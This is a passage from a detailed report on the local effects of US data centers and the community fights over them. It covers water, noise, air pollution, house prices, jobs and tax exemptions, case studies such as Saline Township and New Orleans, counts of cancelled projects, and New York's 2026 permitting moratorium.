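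Dry cooling uses almost no water but needs more electricity. According to technology companies, cooling with water instead of air can cut a data center's electricity use by 25% to 35%, especially in summer. The difference is smaller over a full year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled site used 6% to 10% more total energy per unit of energy used for computing than its evaporatively cooled site. A town that refuses to supply water may therefore increase electricity demand on hot days, when the grid is already under strain.

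Han and colleagues compared 12 companies' water use in 2024 and found that they evaporated between 0.06 and 1.36 liters for each kilowatt-hour their servers used. At those rates, servers that draw 100 MW all year would evaporate about 38,000 to 860,000 gallons a day. The rates are company averages, so individual sites must vary even more.

Daily averages also don't show a water utility's main problem, which is building enough pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year. A data center often uses six times its average on that day, and sometimes more than ten times. A 100 MW data center with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of reserved capacity, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate.

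Many local water systems don't have that much to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer's request for 6 million gallons a day could have used up the entire surplus. A representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". In one Wisconsin town, the utility had less than 2 million gallons a day left in 2024 when a developer asked for 1.2 million, more than 60% of it. That developer is paying over $100 million for upgrades.

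Nationally, Han and colleagues project that by 2030 data centers will account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw, if they use water as intensively as in 2024. Their share of the water that doesn't return to rivers or treatment plants would be 4% to 7%, because they evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, while other customers consume about 12% of theirs.

Residents can rarely check what a particular data center uses. Water utilities and environmental groups interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* complained that, without standard reporting, they can't compare a site's use with what the developer promised.

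### Noise

Most of the noise comes from cooling fans. The servers run day and night, so the noise rarely stops. Transformers also hum, and backup generators are loud during tests.

Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, gathered published readings from six sites. The readings range from 39 to more than 70 dB(A), a decibel scale adjusted for human hearing. An increase of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud, so the top of that range is roughly eight times as loud as the bottom. These are some of the US readings:

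| Site | Reported level | Source of the reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes beside Amazon data centers, Prince William County, Virginia | About 58–65 dB(A), falling to 48–55 after Amazon replaced fans | Mostly residents' own meters |
| Vantage campus with gas turbines, Loudoun County, Virginia | 51–53 dB(A) at a residential property line, where the limit is 55 | A county supervisor's observation |
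| Gas plant for SpaceX's Colossus campuses, Southaven, Mississippi | 39–70 dB(A) | The mayor's readings |
| Near data centers in Chandler, Arizona | About 45–50 decibels | A city official |

These readings can't be used to rank the sites, because people took them at different distances and times, often with uncalibrated meters. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurements of any named US hyperscale data center.

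The dB(A) scale also gives little weight to the low hum that residents complain about most. The scale subtracts about 16 decibels from sound at 125 hertz, so a 65-decibel hum at that pitch registers as 49 dB(A). Low-pitched sound travels farther than high-pitched sound and passes through walls more easily. These effects can explain why people near the Vantage campus reported a hum and vibration even though the readings were within the legal limit. Prince William County has moved toward noise rules that measure low frequencies separately.

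The pitch of a data center's noise depends on the design of its equipment. A fan with six blades turning 1,180 times a minute produces a tone of 118 hertz (6 × 1,180 ÷ 60), and American transformers hum at about 120 hertz. Cooling design may therefore be the best predictor of a site's noise. Engineers estimate that the loudest cooling equipment is 15 to 30 decibels louder than the quietest, but nobody has compared the noise of whole data centers by cooling design.

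Bray and Dominici also found no peer-reviewed studies of the health of people who live near data centers. Residents' accounts of lost sleep may well be accurate, but no one knows how common the problem is or how far from a site it extends.

### Air pollution

Backup generators usually burn diesel. Operators test each one for 50 to 150 hours a year, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). It estimates that testing ten 2.5 MW generators for 100 hours each releases about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A 250 MW campus would need 100 of these generators to cover its whole load, and testing them for as long would release about 120 metric tons a year.

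Gas turbines that supply a data center's everyday power can pollute much more because they run continuously. The company then called xAI applied to install 41 permanent turbines at the Southaven plant. They could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, according to the permit application cited in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. AI Directory reports that the draft permit allowed up to 423 tons of nitrogen oxides.

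*Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* (Stribling) reported that state officials' modeling showed pollution from the turbines would stay within federal and state standards. The state permit board approved the turbines in March 2026 and upheld its decision in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

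The company had already been running temporary turbines there without an air permit. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that considers this illegal, estimates that 27 of them could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 63 tons per turbine, compared with about 10 under the draft permit. The turbines may differ in size, but the gap is large enough to suggest that their type and pollution controls matter more than their number. The company has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026).

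How much pollution people breathe depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance to homes, as well as the tons emitted. The state's model estimates it, but only air monitors near the homes could confirm the estimate.

### Farmland and distance from homes

Data centers are unlikely to take much of the country's farmland. If each of the 977 campuses that Cleanview lists as not yet operating took 1,000 acres of farmland, the total would be about 0.1% of the 880 million acres that the 2022 Census of Agriculture counted.

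The effect on one community can still be large. In Frederick County, Maryland, the county council approved a data-center zone of 2,614 acres, or about four square miles. The change may also be permanent. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists had never heard of a data center closing, so there is little experience of clearing a site for another use.

Many new local ordinances require a minimum distance between data centers and neighboring property, but no single distance suits every site. At a Microsoft data center in Australia, the noise from an enclosed backup generator was 75–77 dB(A) at one meter and 52–58 dB(A) at 20 to 60 meters. But a man Stribling interviewed could hear the Southaven turbines inside his house, about half a mile away.

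### House prices

Studies of house prices disagree, partly because they compare different places. A George Mason University study of Northern Virginia found higher prices closer to data centers, according to the Schar School of Policy and Government's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025). The data centers may stand in areas where homes were already expensive, so the finding doesn't show that they raised prices. A statistical model can adjust only for differences recorded in its data.

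The clearest evidence that data centers lower home values comes from a national study of hyperscale data centers, described in The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). The study estimated that nearby home prices fell by 6.8% after a hyperscale data center opened, or about $27,000 on a $400,000 house. The effect faded beyond about 14 kilometers (nine miles). Other large data centers had little effect on prices.

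*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) found no average effect in Virginia and Texas. It compared homes within 1.5 miles of a data center with homes five to ten miles away. If hyperscale campuses lower prices as far as nine miles away, many of the more distant homes lost value too, and the comparison would understate the drop.

Home prices can also rise across a county while falling near the data center. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found sustained price increases in counties where data centers expanded. New jobs and income can raise demand for housing throughout a county, while noise or an ugly view affects only the closest homes. Higher prices are bad for renters and first-time buyers.

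Any effect on home prices may be brief. Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* reports a Realtor.com analysis in which sale prices rose about 1% in the first year after construction and the difference disappeared by the second. Lawrence Yun, chief economist of the National Association of Realtors, told Real Estate News (2026) that "there is no single data center effect", and the evidence so far is consistent with that.

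### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

A data center needs many workers during construction and few once it opens. When Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024, it expected to employ up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 people permanently. These were forecasts, and Meta had a reason to make them attractive. It has since enlarged the project.

State records show that data centers create few permanent jobs relative to the money invested. Data center operators in Virginia reported about $32.0 billion of investment and 1,197 net new jobs in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one job for every $27 million, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Much of the money buys computer chips and other equipment made elsewhere.

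Data centers tend to go to counties that are already growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit them with jobs that were coming anyway. Economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright therefore compared places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. They found that data-processing employment rose by 56% in the ten years after a first large data center opened, according to Brookings' summary, *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Few people worked in the field to begin with, so a typical county gained only about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change.

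One weakness of the comparison is that developers may cancel projects in places whose economies are about to slow. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, although the finding is not favorable to them.

Alvarez and colleagues tried to solve the same problem differently. Long-distance fiber-optic cables often follow old railroad lines, so some counties were better placed to attract data centers for reasons unrelated to their recent growth. The researchers used this advantage to estimate the effect of data centers. They found lasting gains in total employment, with the effect on construction strongest in the early years. Unlike Bahar and Wright, they also found higher wages.

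Their study covers the whole local economy, including restaurants and other businesses that gain customers, while the estimate of 100 to 200 jobs appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications. Both studies support the claim that data centers create some local jobs, but the total is uncertain.

The industry's own figures are much larger. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, told Pluribus News that the industry supports 5.5 million American jobs (*Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*). That would be about one job in 30. Counts of jobs "supported" usually include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their money, so the number is little help in estimating how many people a new data center will hire.

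### Property tax

Property tax revenue is the strongest argument for accepting a data center, and Loudoun County, Virginia, is the best example. Data centers provide 45% of local taxes in the county's fiscal 2027 budget, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Revenue from them is rising by 14%, and the county is using some of it to fund construction projects without borrowing.

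Loudoun County taxes the computers as business equipment, at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times the $0.805 rate for land and buildings. The computers lose value quickly, so this income lasts only if the owners keep replacing them.

Tax revenue from data centers benefits homeowners, but it doesn't necessarily lower their tax bills. Loudoun County kept its real property tax rate unchanged for 2026, but Blue Ridge Leader reports that the average homeowner's bill would rise by about $141 because homes had become more valuable. The county cut its tax on vehicles. Without data centers, it would have had to raise other taxes or spend less.

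Few places can expect to match Loudoun, which has more than 25 million square feet of operating data centers and a fiber network that dates from AOL's arrival in 1997. But other Virginia counties also benefit from data-center revenue. Neighboring Prince William County collected $293.7 million from data centers in the 2024 tax year, 77% more than the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). The smaller Louisa County, in central Virginia, used data-center revenue to help cut its personal property tax rate by 15%, according to Cville Right Now.

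Local governments can also give away much of this income. In Oregon, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta received $616 million in property-tax reductions from 2016 to 2025, according to Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies. AutoInformed reprinted the group's announcement of its 2026 report.

### Sales-tax exemptions

Counties collect most of the property tax, but states bear much of the cost of exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. That cost has grown faster than several states expected:

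| State | Recent yearly cost | Earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia | $2.5 billion, forecast for fiscal 2026 | About $330 million, the previous forecast for the same year |
| Virginia | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | $1 billion in fiscal 2024 |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion in 2025 | $555 million in 2024 |
| Texas | $1 billion in fiscal 2025 | $130 million, a 2023 forecast for 2025 |

The Georgia, Ohio and recent Texas figures come from Good Jobs First. The recent Virginia figure comes from Brookings and the earlier one from Virginia Business. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported the earlier Texas forecast. Good Jobs First puts Virginia's cost at nearly $2 billion, including local governments' losses. Fourteen states with exemptions publish no full yearly figure, so nobody can calculate a national total.

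Supporters of the exemptions object to calling them subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and that data centers receive the same treatment. This practice makes economic sense because a tax on equipment raises the price of whatever the business sells, and customers may then pay sales tax on that higher price.

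The argument is a fair reply to the claim that data centers get a special favor, but the state still collects less money. Many of the exemptions also differ from ordinary ones because companies must meet local economic targets to qualify (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

The industry also replies that the investment would go elsewhere without the exemptions. Where that is true, the exemptions cost the state nothing, because it couldn't have taxed servers installed somewhere else. But Georgia's official evaluation estimated that 70% of the state's data centers would exist anyway. The state gave up $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025). If the benefits were spread evenly, about $332 million of that went to data centers that would exist without the exemptions.

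The evaluation attributed the remaining 30% of data-center activity to the exemption, including 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs. The lost revenue for that year works out to about $47,000 per job, counting both construction and operations jobs.

Bahar and Wright's results suggest that exemptions matter least to the largest companies. Incentives equaled about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers and 62% in counties with colocation data centers, which create fewer jobs. Companies chose the hyperscale sites mainly for their power, land and fiber.

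A county can therefore gain from a data center while the state as a whole loses. Loudoun receives the property tax, but residents throughout Virginia share the cost of the exemption. In June 2026, Virginia lawmakers kept the exemption through 2035 and added a temporary tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). A data center that draws a constant 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year.

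### Which fears the evidence supports

The fears with the broadest support are that data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost and that sales-tax exemptions cost states far more than planned. Official records from states that want the industry to grow show both problems.

Whether fears about water, noise and air pollution are justified depends on the site. Residents can often judge this before construction if the developer discloses enough about the project. The most useful details are the water needed on the hottest day, the type of cooling and turbines, and the distance to the nearest homes. The property-tax benefit depends just as much on local conditions, including tax rates and any reductions the county grants.

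The evidence is weakest on health. Researchers have barely begun to measure the low-frequency noise that reaches bedrooms, and emission permits can't replace measurements of the air near homes. The effect of the newest gigawatt-scale campuses on house prices is also unknown, because few have operated long enough to study.

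## How a local fight over a data center unfolds

Residents usually learn about a proposed data center late. By the time a public hearing notice goes up, the developer may have spent a year or more choosing the site, asking the utility about power and meeting local officials. But the developer has not yet spent most of the project's money, so it can still withdraw cheaply. Proposals are most likely to fail at this early stage, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

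### Land options and confidentiality agreements

Developers usually start by paying the landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land at an agreed price within a set time. If the local government refuses to rezone the land, the developer lets the option lapse and loses only the fee and the cost of its studies. The landowner has a strong reason to want the project approved, since a data center site can sell for many times the price of farmland, while the neighbors receive nothing from the sale.

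Developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before sharing their plans. If the name of a large technology company got out, landowners would raise their prices and competitors would learn where the company wants to expand. Officials often sign because they fear losing the investment to another county. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed one for a data center campus that the public knew only as Project Blue. Residents later learned from county documents that Amazon was the likely user.

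Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) can hurt the developer later, because officials who have signed one can't answer basic questions at the first public meeting, and residents may conclude that the decision has already been made. Secrecy and disputed siting decisions were common complaints in the Reddit posts that Koyama and colleagues analyzed. Complaints about NDAs have led some states to restrict them, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Data Center Watch tracks local opposition for 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company.

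Residents can search land records and request officials' emails under public-records laws, which often exempt trade secrets. Officials can refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement, or they can agree to keep the company's name secret for a few months but insist on publishing the project's power and water needs before any hearing.

### Bans that come before a proposal

Some local governments no longer wait for a developer to arrive. More than 100 had passed bans or restrictions by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Data Center Watch describes several places that acted without a proposal of their own:

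| Place | Date in 2026 | Action | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One-year moratorium | Google had proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18-month moratorium | The county wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six-month moratorium | Developers had approached neighboring towns |
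| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Moratorium through 2031 | Officials cited the limited local water supply |

A moratorium gives officials time to write rules on where data centers may go and how much noise they may make. Without those rules, a town may have to judge a large project under a zoning code that never mentions data centers. But a moratorium expires, and it may not cover applications that a developer has already filed. It also doesn't apply outside the town's borders, so Superior can't stop the data center in Hermantown.

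### The application and the hearings

A rezoning application usually includes a map of the site and studies of its effects on traffic, drainage and noise. The local planning staff reviews the application and writes a recommendation. A planning commission, normally made up of appointed residents, then holds a hearing and advises the elected council or county board, which often holds another hearing before it votes.

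Besides speaking at these meetings, residents can hire an engineer to check the noise study or ask the board to postpone its vote until the developer supplies missing information. In some states, nearby landowners can file a formal protest that raises the vote needed to approve the rezoning above a simple majority.

Many arguments at hearings are about who pays. Lorraine McAvoy, a local resident, said of the cost of new infrastructure, "It doesn't go to the developer" (Fortune, 2026). A local board has little control over electricity rates but much more over noise, building height and distance from homes.

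Opponents have also become better organized. Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. The number then barely grew, reaching 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Online petitions can draw far more people than live near a site. One against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures, but officials can't easily tell how many came from their own voters.

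The developer can respond by moving buildings farther from homes, choosing quieter fans or reducing water use. It can also withdraw, which often seems better than losing because many zoning codes bar an applicant from trying again on the same land for a year or so after a refusal, but not after a withdrawal. In September 2025, Google withdrew its request for a campus of more than 450 acres in Indianapolis at the meeting where the council was due to vote.

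In the summer of 2026, several developers withdrew their proposals before a final vote. In Hoffman Estates, Illinois, the developer dropped its request to rezone 186 acres on July 1. The dispute also raised the question of how much say neighboring communities should have (Dougherty, 2026, *Developer withdraws rezoning request for controversial data center in Hoffman Estates*). Residents of those communities may hear the fans and share the roads, but they don't elect the board that decides on the project.

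Officials in Citrus County, Florida, had imposed a moratorium on future data centers, but hearings on an existing proposal were still scheduled. The county canceled them in June after the applicant withdrew (Espy, 2026, *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*).

Even a fairly small data center can face local opposition. In Raleigh, North Carolina, an applicant proposed one of about 100,000 square feet and asked the city to annex the site, bringing the land inside the city limits. The applicant withdrew after residents objected and council members raised concerns, according to ABC11's *Raleigh data center proposal withdrawn after community opposition* (2026).

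### The vote

The elected board can approve a rezoning, refuse it, postpone it or attach conditions. Courts usually give a board wide freedom because a rezoning is a policy decision. Officials have less freedom when they review a site plan for land where the zoning already allows a data center. They mostly check whether the plan follows the rules, and they may have no legal basis for refusing one that does.

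The type of approval can matter more than the number of protesters. In October 2026, the planning commission in Van Buren Township, Michigan, approved the site plan for a 1 GW Google data center near Detroit's airport. It was the last major permit the project needed, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026). Michigan law requires a commission to approve a site plan that meets the local ordinance, so opponents at that stage need to find a rule the plan breaks.

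The firm Relae counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans on data centers. Developers withdrew the other five.

By that count, official decisions ended 11 of the 16 projects. Withdrawals are probably undercounted, because a developer who gives up before filing an application leaves little public record, whereas a refusal always leaves one.

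### Lawsuits, referendums and recalls

A vote doesn't always end the dispute. TechRadar reported that developers have begun suing local governments over bans and restrictions. It also described reports that private intelligence firms sell dossiers on data center critics to help companies deal with them.

Residents can also sue, and their strongest arguments are often about procedure. In December 2023, after a meeting of about 27 hours, the board of Prince William County, Virginia, voted 4–3, with one abstention, to approve the Digital Gateway, a plan for data centers on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. In August 2025, a judge voided the rezonings because the county hadn't properly advertised the hearing in a newspaper. The developers appealed.

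In many places, residents can also force a referendum on a rezoning by collecting enough signatures, often within a few weeks of the board's decision. Voters then decide whether the rezoning stands. A referendum can normally overturn only policy decisions such as a rezoning, not a site plan approval. Residents may also be able to propose their own measure, such as a ban or a rule that voters must approve every large data center.

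Data centers won only one of more than 40 local votes on November 3, 2026, according to *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026). AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reported that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans. Residents organize these votes where opposition is already strong, so the results aren't a random sample of local opinion. The results also don't mean that voters stopped 40 projects, because some measures dealt with zoning or noise limits and some places had no active proposal.

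A recall removes an elected official before the end of a term. It can change how a board votes on the next project, but it doesn't cancel earlier approvals. Once a developer has permits and has started building, many states protect its right to finish under the rules that applied at the time. Voting an official out in an ordinary election may not stop a project either. The head of the Prince William board, a supporter of the Digital Gateway, lost her party's primary in June 2023, but the outgoing board still approved the project that December.

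### Saline Township: refused, then built

Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused a data center but got one anyway. In September 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for the developer Related Digital. Fortune (2026) attributed the vote to residents, but the board cast it.

Related Digital and the landowners sued within days. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, a complete ban on a lawful use of land. Michigan law forbids this where there is a demonstrated need for that use. The township faced a long and expensive case against a much richer opponent and settled in October. The settlement allowed the data center but limited its noise and water use and provided some money for the community.

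The campus will supply computing to OpenAI through Oracle and draw up to 1.4 GW. The contractor had broken ground by June 2026. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) describes a 250-acre site employing about 700 union construction workers.

The argument then moved to taxes. Oracle wanted a 12-year tax abatement for the project, whose estimated cost had passed $43 billion by July, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026). *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) valued the tax break at $147 million a year. Michigan created these abatements for manufacturers that employ many people, and Gardner found that some people doubted data centers should get them.

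By July 14, the board could no longer stop the project, but it could still limit the tax abatement. *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026) reported that the board approved the abatement unanimously that day but capped it at the original project cost of $4.8 billion. The cap is about 11% of the newer cost estimate, and it may have reduced the $147 million that Gardner reported the day before the vote.

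Permits for parts of the project can keep a dispute going during construction. A new permit request at the end of July involved the Saline River (Braddock, 2026, *Saline River at center of permit request*). Residents can comment on such a request, but the agency's review is usually narrow. The agency can consider how construction would affect the river, but not whether the township needs a data center.

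Oracle says its cooling system will need to be filled with water only once and won't evaporate any, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026). That promise goes further than the usual "closed-loop" label because it also covers how heat leaves the building. Beatrice Fullen, Oracle's vice president of community engagement, said she hoped to "continue this dialogue and have an open discussion" about AI's benefits, but the decision that mattered most to opponents in Saline Township had already been made.

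### New Orleans: a ban to buy time

New Orleans stopped a data center much earlier. In the first half of 2026, the city council banned data centers for a year after news broke that a company called MS Solar Grid Data was looking at a site in New Orleans East.

The council's stated reason was that the law didn't define data centers. Council President JP Morrell said they would not be permitted "until we figure out what the hell a data center is in the law", Axios reported. Without a definition, zoning officials may have to treat a data center as a warehouse or an office building, and the rules for those uses don't cover rows of diesel generators.

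The ban meant the city didn't have to make that choice in a hurry. It was also easier to defend than a permanent ban, because it excluded data centers only while the city wrote rules. The council will have to choose those rules, extend the ban or let it expire in 2027.

### Edgecombe County: several problems at once

Energy Storage Solutions planned a $19.2 billion AI campus in a business park in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, and had paid a deposit on the land. Residents questioned how the campus would affect water supplies, electricity costs and air quality, and the county discussed a two-year moratorium.

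By the beginning of August 2026, the company had dropped the project. The county commissioners voted to return its deposit, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). TMC Insight attributes the decision to drop the project to delays, local resistance and investors' concerns.

Local opposition and financing problems can make each other worse. The threat of a moratorium makes a project riskier, so investors may hesitate, and a developer without firm financing has more trouble convincing residents that it will keep its promises. A project may also never have had the financing, in which case it would have failed even in a county that wanted it.

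### Mount Pleasant: a village that wanted the project

Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, had a particular reason to welcome Microsoft. The village had borrowed heavily to buy and prepare land for a giant factory that the electronics company Foxconn announced in 2017. Foxconn built only a small part of it, leaving the village with debts, roads, water pipes and a lot of empty land.

Microsoft bought much of that land and in 2024 announced a $3.3 billion data center there. Its property taxes would help repay what the village had borrowed. In January 2026, the village board approved plans for 15 more data center buildings.

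In neighboring Caledonia, Microsoft asked to rezone 244 acres, met strong opposition, and withdrew the plan in October 2025. Both communities are in the same county and were dealing with the same company, so the land probably explains much of the difference. Mount Pleasant had bought out homeowners and farmers years earlier for Foxconn, and it already had an industrial site. Caledonia would have had to give up open land, and it had no comparable debt to repay.

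### Redesign or a move elsewhere

A city's refusal may change a project without ending it. In August 2025, the Tucson city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data center that would have used city water. The developer kept the site under county rules and switched to a cooling design that needs much less water. The new design addressed residents' objections about water, but the data center would still need a great deal of electricity.

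Other developers look for a different town. In November 2026, the backers of a $10 billion project on 423 acres stopped considering Delhi Township, Michigan, after residents and officials immediately objected, according to *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project* (Roth, 2026). In Virginia, Amazon abandoned a $427 million plan after neighbors fought it, according to *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan* (Ehsan, 2026). A withdrawal is a clear victory for the residents, but its effect on the industry depends on whether the company builds the same capacity elsewhere.

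### How many projects opposition has stopped

Three organizations publish the main national counts, and each measures something different:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
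| Heatmap News | 2026 to early October | Canceled after sustained local opposition | – | $260 billion |
| McLaren, citing Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

The 2025 total comes from Fortune, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the figures for the first quarter.

Data Center Watch's totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. Its first report, which covered the period up to March 2025, counted $64 billion in projects, of which $18 billion was blocked and the rest delayed. A project that stays on hold for six months could appear in two quarterly figures, so adding them together may overstate the total.

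Heatmap Pro, the research service of Heatmap News, counts only cancellations, which it finds through regulatory filings, local news and a continuing survey of public officials. Its yearly count rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). In 2026, about half of the $260 billion in cancellations came in the third quarter.

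The true total is probably higher. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and Heatmap Pro's total leaves out some projects that statewide pauses have stalled.

Heatmap Pro's figure for the third quarter is about $130 billion, twice Relae's $64 billion. A few very large projects could explain the gap. The Edgecombe campus alone would make up 30% of Relae's total. The announced price of a single project can also vary widely. If Saline Township had stopped its data center, a researcher could have recorded a loss of $4.8 billion, $16 billion or $43 billion, depending on the date and what the estimate included.

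*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives $271 million as the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. This must be a misprint, probably for $271 billion, since Relae's total for one quarter was $64 billion. McGuireWoods' August 2026 estimate of $64 billion blocked or delayed equals Relae's figure only by coincidence. It matches Data Center Watch's first report, so it is probably more than a year out of date.

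Heatmap Pro also reports that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. The canceled share of the contested money is smaller. About $1 trillion of investment still faces sustained or meaningful opposition, nearly four times the amount canceled. This may be because smaller projects are easier to defeat, or because many of the largest disputes are still undecided.

### Why it is hard to blame opposition for a delay

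A refusal is easy to attribute to local government, and the meeting minutes often record why officials voted as they did. Delays and withdrawals are harder to attribute because the developer may have several problems and can choose which one to mention.

Diode Ventures withdrew a data center project in Henderson County, in rural East Texas, after a local backlash. *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026) reports that the company attributed its decision to Governor Greg Abbott's tougher stance on data centers in rural areas. Abbott may have been responding to the same kind of anger that Henderson County residents expressed, so the two causes may not be separate. This makes it difficult for a researcher to decide whether to count the withdrawal as a victory for local opponents.

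Developers' explanations for dropping a project can overstate or understate the role of protesters. A company that couldn't find a customer may prefer to blame protesters, while one that hopes to build in the next county may not want to admit that protesters beat it.

Delays are also common without any opposition. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the capacity due that year could be late. Suppose half of all projects would run late even without opposition. Of 40 projects that face protests, about 20 would then be late anyway. If 28 were late, the protests would account for only about eight of the delays, but a list of "projects delayed amid opposition" would include all 28.

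Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing contested projects with unopposed ones of similar size, power supply and financing. Size matters because large projects attract more protests and also take longer to build. None of the three counts includes this comparison, so they are best read as lists of projects that met opposition and then ran into trouble.

### The share of planned capacity

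The canceled projects are a small part of what developers have announced. Those canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Thomas's estimate that 90 GW was more than a quarter of planned capacity implies a national total of up to 360 GW, so the 2025 cancellations come to a little over 1%. Gizmodo instead compares them with a forecast that US data centers will need 106 GW in 2035, which gives about 4%. The 4% figure may be fairer, since much of the announced capacity will never be built.

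Heatmap Pro's total for 2026 is in dollars, so it must be converted to gigawatts. The Saline Township campus costs $11 billion or $31 billion per gigawatt, based on total cost estimates of $16 billion and $43 billion. At those prices, $260 billion would pay for about 8 to 23 GW, or roughly 2% to 7% of planned capacity. If the projects that don't disclose their cost are similar in size to those that do, the range rises to about 4% to 11%. The $1 trillion in projects still facing opposition would be another 9% to 25% of planned capacity.

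Data Center Watch gives a much higher share, but it compares the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter only with the large developments it began tracking in those months, not with everything developers plan to build. The blocked or delayed projects equaled more than half of those new developments, though Data Center Watch may have begun tracking some of them earlier.

Developers are still proposing projects much faster than opponents can stop them. Hispa's count for 2026 works out to about 246 new projects per quarter, or roughly 15 for every project that Relae recorded as stopped between July and September.

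## How the opposition reached state laws, Congress and the 2026 elections

A developer that loses in one town can try another, so many opponents also want statewide limits. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas paused some approvals across their states. Data centers then became an issue in races for governor and Congress, and on November 3 voters decided more than 40 local measures about them.

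### New York's moratorium

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, making New York the first state with a statewide moratorium on data centers. The order has no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gives the moratorium's length as up to one year, but one year is Hochul's estimate of how long a required study will take.

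The order affects only permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. A large data center may need one to run a gas plant, for instance. The department must stop work on applications for data centers that can draw 50 MW or more, if it has discretion over whether to grant the permit. Another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), describes what the order leaves out:

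- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium
- applications that the department had found complete before the order
- permits and approvals from local governments

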